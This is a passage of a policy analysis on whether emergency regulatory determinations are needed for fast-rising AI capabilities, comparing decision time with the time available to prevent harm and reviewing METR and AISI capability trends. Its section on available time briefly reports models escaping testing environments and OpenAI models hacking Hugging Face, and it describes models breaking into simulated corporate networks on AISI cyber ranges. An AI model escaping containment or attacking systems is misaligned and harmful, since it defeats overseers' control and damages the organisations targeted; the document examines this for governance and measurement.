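# Do dangerous AI capabilities arrive too fast for deliberative decisions? The case for and against emergency determinations

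## What an emergency determination is and when it would be needed

An emergency determination is a provisional finding that an artificial intelligence (AI) model is dangerous enough to fall under restrictions. A small body or a single official makes the finding at once, the restrictions bind the developer immediately, and a review follows. Ordinarily, a body makes this kind of finding through a deliberative determination, in which its members consult, take evidence, and then vote or agree. The usual argument for emergency determinations is that AI models gain abilities quickly while treaty conferences and committees meet rarely, so a model that can help someone build a weapon might cause harm between meetings. Whether this argument holds in a given case depends on how much time there is to prevent the harm and how long the institution takes to act.

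### Models, thresholds and findings

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks notable models, a wider group than frontier models. Of those it counted as developed in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

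A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model becomes subject to restrictions. A typical one is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Developers wrote many of the existing thresholds themselves, in documents that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) calls frontier safety policies. In these, a company commits in advance to particular safety measures if its model crosses a given threshold. Meta's policy, for instance, ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk level. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish one.

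A determination, as used here, is an authoritative finding with binding consequences, so it has to come from a body with legal power over the developer. A company's own judgement that its model has crossed its own threshold does not qualify. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, but they did so under largely voluntary commitments, and no outside authority had determined that a threshold was crossed.

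Someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because test results need interpretation and can be disputed. Most treaty proposals start from a simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and checking a model against such a limit is close to arithmetic. On capability tests, the paper reports the researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur produce a pathogen.

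The treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023, which Scholefield and colleagues also review, includes an example of a deliberative decision. Its member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the computing threshold above which the treaty restricts development. All of them would take part in deciding which class of models the restrictions cover.

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from state officials and outside experts that would give the state an emergency power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI system (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Johnson (2026) in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic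 releases*. The recommendations are for legislation, so the power does not yet exist.

Other proposals fall between the two. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill under which a judge in Washington could halt a model. The condition, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), is an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. A judge can act faster than a conference of states but still has to weigh evidence.

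### The stake of states without a frontier developer

Most states have no company or laboratory that builds frontier models, but a late determination can still hurt them. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers often build a system in one country and deploy it in another, and that the harm may occur in a country that had no part in building it. That country's government cannot inspect the model before release or order the developer to stop, so it depends on others to notice the danger and act in time.

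It also has an interest in who decides. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect that an AI crisis would produce new rules quickly and that governments which were unprepared or excluded would have those rules imposed on them. In June 2026, users abroad lost access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a decision by a government they had not elected. The United States placed export controls on the models, and the company disabled both for all its customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, described the order as a directive to halt foreign use. Later in the year the US administration drew up a wider framework for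 models but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, wrote that it was unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

So a state that doesn't develop advanced AI can be harmed by decisions that are too slow or too hasty. This tradeoff is greatest under a treaty, where moving a decision from the full membership to a few officials takes away the state's vote. The state has less to lose when the decision is made under the domestic law of a country that does develop advanced AI. A Kenyan or Uruguayan official has no seat in the California legislature or in a Washington court, however long either deliberates. But that official can still ask for a finding that comes early, rests on good evidence, and reaches other governments promptly.

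### Available time and decision time

Available time (W) is the time from the first credible evidence of a dangerous capability to the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. Decision time (D) is the time from that same evidence to when a binding measure takes effect.

Both clocks start when anyone first has the evidence, and that is often the developer. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have more capable systems internally than they offer the public, and that outsiders lack much of what those companies learn from their own tests. If a company waits three weeks to report a worrying result, those three weeks count toward D. A regulator that starts counting on the day it hears of the result will underestimate D.

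Legal wording can similarly waste part of W. An engineer may find evidence of a threat credible long before the threat is "imminent" in the sense used in Anthropic's draft bill. If an emergency power can be used only once a threat is imminent, the earlier part of W is lost, however quickly a judge rules.

Several kinds of event can bring W to an end.

- **Release.** When a company offers a model through its own servers, it can still withdraw the service, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Release therefore ends W only for harms that need brief access. If a user has already obtained working instructions for a weapon, shutting down the model does not take them back.
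- **Publication of weights.** The weights are the numerical values that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall them. Users can also strip out safeguards more easily and work where no one monitors them.
- **Theft.** Stolen weights have much the same effect, with the added difficulty that the developer may not notice. W can be over before anyone knows it.
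- **First serious misuse.** This ends W for the people it harms, even if there is still time to prevent a repetition. Newsom's order of September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to create biological weapons with AI products.
- **Harmful action by the model itself.** No release need come first. The California announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. One such case, in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, prompted a bipartisan bill in Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

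W ends when the first of these makes the harm in question impossible to prevent, so the same model can have different values of W for different harms. There might be months to prevent a pandemic that a user would need a laboratory to start, but hours to prevent a cyberattack.

D breaks down into stages, most of which are easy to forget when people talk about how fast a body can "decide":

D = gathering evidence + convening + deciding + notifying + complying

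Gathering evidence covers testing and reporting the results to the body in charge. Convening is the wait until that body can meet. Deciding includes debate, drafting and the vote. Notification means sending the order to the developer, and to other governments where a treaty requires it. Compliance ends when the developer has switched off the service, secured the weights or cancelled the release. Where stages overlap, their sum somewhat overstates D.

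An emergency procedure saves most of its time on convening and deciding. It shortens testing and compliance much less, so even a single official with full powers cannot reduce the total time below a certain minimum. Preparation can lower that minimum. California's recommendations would require companies to draw up verified protocols for shutting a model down, and Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define in advance the conditions that trigger their crisis powers. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that current shutdown proposals leave unclear who gives the order, what it switches off and when it is justified. Officials who had to answer those questions for the first time during an emergency would add days to the deciding stage.

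With both quantities defined, a case can come out in three ways.

| Comparison | What follows |
|---|---|
| Deliberative D is no longer than W | Deliberation suffices |
| Deliberative D is longer than W, emergency D is not | An emergency power helps, unless a default hold would have covered the case |
| Even emergency D is longer than W | Only measures that act automatically help |

A default hold is a standing rule that a developer may not release a model until a reviewer has examined it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) contrasts emergency powers, which might restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, with approval rules that try to prevent the emergency far in advance, like aircraft certification or the staged approval of new drugs. Under a hold, release and publication cannot end W while the review lasts, so a committee may have plenty of time to decide a case that seemed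 to need an emergency order. A hold does not protect against theft of the model or against damage the model does during its developer's own tests.

The other automatic measures also rely on a decision made beforehand. A binding rule can require a developer to stop as soon as a specified test gives a specified result. Regulators can also add a buffer by setting the threshold below the level they think is dangerous. The evidence that starts both clocks then arrives earlier, while the event that ends W happens at the same time as before, so W grows.

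The main weakness of this comparison is that nobody knows W in advance. An official has to estimate it from past cases and from how fast capabilities are rising, and should state the estimate as a range. A 60-day procedure might be fast enough in nine cases out of ten and disastrously late in the tenth. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the tenth case would be. Even if the comparison favours an emergency power, it does not settle whether to create one, since officials can use it wrongly.

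### An invented case

Suppose a treaty has created a conference of member states and a panel of three officials who can issue provisional orders. On 1 March 2027, an outside laboratory reports that a new, unreleased model gives novices substantial help in producing a dangerous pathogen. The developer plans to publish the weights. The figures in this example are made up, and the stages run one after another.

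| Stage | Conference of states | Panel of three |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | 21 days | 3 days |
| Convening | 30 days | 1 day |
| Deciding | 5 days | 1 day |
| Notifying | 2 days | 1 day |
| Complying | 7 days | 2 days |
| **Decision time (D)** | **65 days** | **8 days** |
| **Measure in effect** | **5 May** | **9 March** |

If the developer plans to publish on 1 June, W is 92 days. The conference finishes with 27 days to spare and every member state has its say, so the panel has no reason to act.

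If the publication date were 29 March instead, W would be only 28 days. The conference would forbid the release 37 days after the weights had been published. The panel's order would take effect 20 days before publication, so the emergency power would work as its supporters intend. However, the power would be unnecessary if the treaty contained a default hold, because the developer could not lawfully publish on 29 March and the conference could take its full 65 days.

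If publication is due on 5 March, W is 4 days and the panel is 4 days late. More power would not help unless the panel also became twice as fast. A default hold would stop the release, as would a rule, already in force, that suspends any plan to publish after this particular test result.

Suppose that, in the middle version, the developer's own staff had seen the same result on 8 February and told nobody. Measured from that date, W is 49 days and the conference's D is 86, so the shortfall is still 37 days, but some of the delay is now avoidable. If the developer had been required to report at once, and the conference could meet on 10 days' notice instead of 30, the conference's measure would have taken effect on 25 March, four days before publication. These two fairly modest changes to the deliberative procedure would have made the emergency panel unnecessary in this case, without taking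 the vote away from anyone. Such changes will not always be enough, but anyone who proposes an emergency power ought to check first whether they would be.

### Fast models and slow laws

People who argue for emergency powers often start from the point that AI changes faster than law. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Their example of a rule that new technology can make outdated is the use of training computation to decide which models need special care. Developers have since found that they can improve results by letting a model use more computation when it answers, which a limit on training computation does not capture.

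*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a structured survey of experts on the future of European AI governance. In it, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI development would outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade. One respondent said that the European Union's AI Act took several years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed and premature.

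The mismatch is real, but an emergency determination depends on how quickly a regulator can make a finding under an existing law, not on how quickly a legislature can write a new one. Even a slow legislature can give a regulator the power to act quickly. Scholefield and colleagues note that the AI Act leaves revisions of its computing threshold to a standing office, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order gave the equivalent task to the Secretary of Commerce. Revising either threshold would not require a new statute. Scholefield and colleagues also recommend a treaty that would surely take years to negotiate but would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

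We also cannot infer W from rapid progress alone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still have a margin. They add that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Similarly, a capability that rises quickly leaves a long W if testers catch it early and the developer keeps the model in-house, while one that rises slowly leaves almost none if the first good evidence comes a day before the developer releases the weights publicly.

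Delegation also has limits. A regulator can act only within its mandate, which may not cover a danger the legislature did not foresee. If a government lacks the necessary power, its legislature must first pass a law to create it, and D includes the years that takes, even if the proposed emergency body would act quickly once established. At the start of December 2026, Newsom was planning an order to get around this problem in California by letting state agencies fast-track new AI rules. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reported that the preparations would begin before the legislature had passed the laws in question.

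## Measuring how fast dangerous capabilities rise and whether they jump

The time available to prevent a harm (W) depends partly on how quickly and how steadily AI models gain the ability to cause it. If a capability rises steeply but steadily, officials can estimate roughly when it will reach a threshold and schedule a review before then. If it jumps instead, a model may cross a threshold that its predecessor was nowhere near, and officials will have no evidence of this until the model exists. Most of the measurements come from tests of software and hacking skills, so they bear directly on cyberattacks but only loosely on biological weapons.

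### Estimating a time horizon

The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it is hard to tell from an ordinary benchmark score what a model can do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure as follows.

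1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, from a few seconds' work to more than 20 hours'.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable human time, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
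3. A model attempts each task six times, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A technical note from METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 4 hours, the 80% horizon is 1 hour when β is 1 and 15 minutes when β is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability. A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry, but an attacker who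 gets a single attempt needs a higher rate.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 16-hour horizon might take an afternoon to finish a task that takes a person 16 hours.

A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks in practice. The runs should take about a day, but equipment fails, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated. A regulator that relied on this method would have to add those weeks to the evidence-gathering stage of its decision time (D).

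### Doubling times and yearly growth

METR plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend. In March 2025, the trend for models since 2019 had a doubling time of about 7 months. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had by then reached time horizons of 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

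The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same idea to hacking. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system, and it focuses on the 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends.

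A doubling time of d months means that the time horizon multiplies by 2^(12/d) in a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Software tasks, January 2026 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| Software tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| Cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

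At the latest rate, the time horizon would grow tenfold between two annual meetings of a treaty's members, and by about 50% over the 65 days that the invented conference in the previous section took to decide. So a body that meets once a year would face models far more capable than those it last considered, while a body that can act in two months would still face models fairly similar to the one it is judging.

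Some of the apparent acceleration between March 2025 and January 2026 comes from the choice of period and tasks, which differed between METR's estimates. When METR recalculated the doubling time for the whole period from 2019 with its new tasks, using the old estimates for the earliest models, it again got about 7 months. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones.

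There is still good reason to think growth has been faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that growth had risen from threefold to about tenfold a year, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning was that developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and could not sustain that pace once this spending made up a large share of their budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

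The growth rate of time horizons is also more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including tasks that people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times have a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another. An error that stretches every task length by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

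A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest rate. If a treaty set its threshold at a 40-hour time horizon, an official who knew the growth rate exactly could still predict the crossing four months too early or too late, an error longer than many decision procedures take. The trend is a reasonable guide to how much models will improve between meetings, but not to the month in which they will cross a particular threshold.

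### Telling a jump from a steep trend

A jump is a gain larger than the earlier trend predicts, even allowing for the trend's margin of error. Tenfold growth in a year is not a jump if the trend was already that steep. Models are released one at a time, so even a smooth trend appears as a series of steps. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model released six months after its predecessor should have about three times its time horizon. A threefold gain after two months might be a jump, because the trend predicts a factor of only 1.5.

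The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought a very fast rise was possible, perhaps to an 8-hour horizon by summer 2025. That August, he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been around 50% faster than its historical rate. Several companies had completed much larger training runs without producing any very large jumps.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covered a longer period. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each of four capability measures, then checked which curve best predicted the later results. On three measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast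 as the others. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, a single line fitted best.

A jump and a steeper trend can occur together, and at first they are hard to tell apart. The three measures that accelerated are mostly tests of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that abilities that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

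### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The boldest estimate of its gain comes from a forum analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models had been gaining 15.7 points a year on this index. If the trend line breaks at Opus 4.6, the rate afterwards is 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times as fast, so two months at the new rate equal about 8.6 months of earlier progress. The time horizon had been doubling roughly every three months, so 8.6 months equals 2.86 doublings. Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon, which puts the estimate for Mythos Preview at 87 hours.

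Each step is shaky. Placing the break one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, reduces the speed-up from 4.28-fold to 1.86-fold. Reading Anthropic's graph by eye gives a gain of about 8 points, which is closer to six months of progress than to eight. The last step assumes that the index and the time horizon will keep rising together. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, and the analysis concludes that the jump was probably an outlier.

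Mythos Preview may well have been a jump, but METR's time horizons cannot establish it. METR's direct measurement was at least 16 hours, which is also the point above which its tasks at the time gave no reliable result. A trend that doubled every 131 days would have risen from 12 hours, the starting point for Opus 4.6, to 16.6 hours in the same two months. METR's figure is therefore compatible with no jump, but also with 87 hours. The 12-hour starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, and ordinary growth would have carried the top of that range past 90 hours by April.

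AISI calculated how much Mythos Preview changes METR's trend at the 80% success rate. Including the model shortens the doubling time since late 2024 from 4.2 months to 4.0. This small change is weak evidence against a jump, because one model can only slightly shift a trend fitted to many, and the ceiling on the tasks would have hidden any larger gain.

AISI's own hacking tests are better evidence that something unusual happened. Before Mythos Preview, AISI's estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out of the data, so the trend was fairly stable. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI had limited how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

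### Evidence from inside a developer

Better evidence on that question came in November 2026, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and examining results for models the company had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the estimate fell to 1.4.

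*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the growth rate may keep rising, since better models would speed up work on their successors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

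The unreleased models also help show whether Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or the start of faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably describe a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that the internal models make this view untenable. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a substantial jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A jump followed by faster progress seems more plausible, partly because Epoch AI found the same pattern when reasoning models appeared. If so, an official who dismissed Mythos Preview as an outlier in April would have underestimated the models that came later in the year.

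Few people can check any of this. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. The notice adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. A state without a frontier developer therefore has to take the conclusions largely on trust.

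The work was also slow compared with what it measured. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days later, which is slightly more than one doubling time. Nobody had asked METR for an emergency finding, and an evaluator in a hurry could have been faster. Still, a specialist team with unusual access concluded only that it was plausible the models had crossed the threshold, and a body making a binding determination would have had to decide whether that was enough.

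### Sudden success on whole attacks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to take over. AISI uses ranges alongside its shorter tasks because a real attack consists of many steps that have to work together. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the model (a version saved later in its development), which did better and also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower".

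On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results on the most difficult range it had built. AISI staff had hardened the range's network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it unaided in every run they completed, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

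| Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | First completion by any model |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

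A moderate improvement in skill can take a model from no successes to complete success, which looks like a jump. Suppose a model must get all 32 steps of an attack right and has the same chance of success at each. With a 90% chance per step, it completes the attack 3% of the time. With 95%, it completes it 19% of the time, and with 99%, 72%. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which makes the rise less steep, but success on the whole attack can still rise much more abruptly than the underlying skills.

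ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments, shows how much AI performance can change within a year. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his reviews of the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The test does not measure dangerous capabilities, and scores eight months apart do not show whether performance jumped or climbed steeply. The distinction would hardly matter to a body that meets once a year, because models went from under 1% to over 70% in less than the time between meetings.

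### Emergent abilities and what averages hide

Researchers have argued about sudden gains in AI abilities for years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a number of tasks, including some arithmetic, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities behave like this, tests on smaller models give no warning of them.

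Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that most of the sharpness came from how researchers scored the answers. Many of the tasks gave credit only if every character was right, so the arithmetic is the same as for the 32-step attack. When the three rescored the same models' answers with measures that gave partial credit, the improvement was smooth.

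Their argument implies that partial progress can be visible before full success, which helps forecasters. It is less reassuring about harm, which can also be all-or-nothing, because an attacker who fails at the last step has not taken over the network. Smooth scores before the threshold help only if someone is measuring partial progress and knows which ability to look for.

Later work tried to predict such abilities. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared the benchmark results of many public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could predict from weaker models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models further on the task they wanted to predict,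 which made the ability appear earlier. They report that in some cases they could then predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. Both methods require a good test for the ability, and for a dangerous ability someone has to write that test before the model exists.

Average scores can also conceal sudden changes on single tasks. METR found that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes therefore does not mean that it had an even chance at every task of roughly that length.

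An overall trend can hide jumps on individual tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were released two and a half months apart, and METR lists six of its public tasks that the older model did not always solve. From the older model to the newer one, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these tasks, from 0% to 83% on another, and from 25% or 50% to between 86% and 100% on three more. It stayed at zero on the sixth. If one task in a set of 228 goes from 0% to 100%, the plain average rises by less than half a percentage point, so nobody would notice the jump on a graph of the average, even if that task were the one that mattered for a weapon.

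Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of a temperature scale, so a score can't show how large a leap a new model represents. For example, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Today's leading models are well past 30 minutes, so their recent proportional gains probably reflect larger real improvements than the same proportional gains did a few years ago.

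A regulator can use the trend in time horizons to decide how often to test, but the trend cannot replace a test of the dangerous ability itself. If a capability threshold concerns help with a particular weapon, the regulator has to test each new model for that ability.

### Where the measurements are weakest

The best models have more than once become too capable for the tests to measure, and long tasks are expensive to make. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January 2026 set that take a person 8 hours or more, people had been timed on only five. AISI had six such tasks. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the headline figure a lot. When METR left out its public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model had done so well on a few of them.

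The fitted curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its performance improves. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The general trend holds despite such problems, but if a regulation took effect at exactly 10 hours, whether it applied to a model would depend heavily on the statistician's choices.

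Even forecasters who know the method well can be surprised. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and by March she considered her forecast much too low. In November, the best public models were at 27 hours on METR's new tasks, close to her original median, though the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

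Models are also weaker at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

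Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, using data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. At the 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

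How much this matters depends on the harm. Naam's objection is weaker for hacking, because a hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, which makes hacking similar to the checkable tasks on which models do best. The larger doubt about cyberattacks is that AISI's ranges have no active defenders, so, as AISI notes, its results leave open how well models would do against defended, real-world systems. A model that takes over a range may be stopped on a real network by staff who notice it, but many small organisations have no such staff.

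The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. METR's tasks and AISI's cyber suite contain no laboratory work, so officials cannot assume that their doubling times apply to biology. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons at any given date, so a 27-hour horizon in software does not show how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen. Officials who worry mainly about biology have no comparable doubling time to plan with. They have to rely on tests of each new model, and the developer often runs those tests.

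## Allowing for gains made after a model is trained

Even if a regulator tests every new model, developers and users can make a model more capable after its test. A finding that the model falls short of a capability threshold can then become outdated without any new release. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training.

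Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through methods such as prompts, tools, further training and extra computing at the time of use. A reviewer does this for a few weeks on a fixed budget, while users can continue for as long as they have the model.

### Five sources of gain

Further training requires the most access. A developer can train a finished model a little more on selected material, which is called fine-tuning, or reward it for successful attempts. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Customers can fine-tune a model if its developer sells that service. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do it without the developer's permission.

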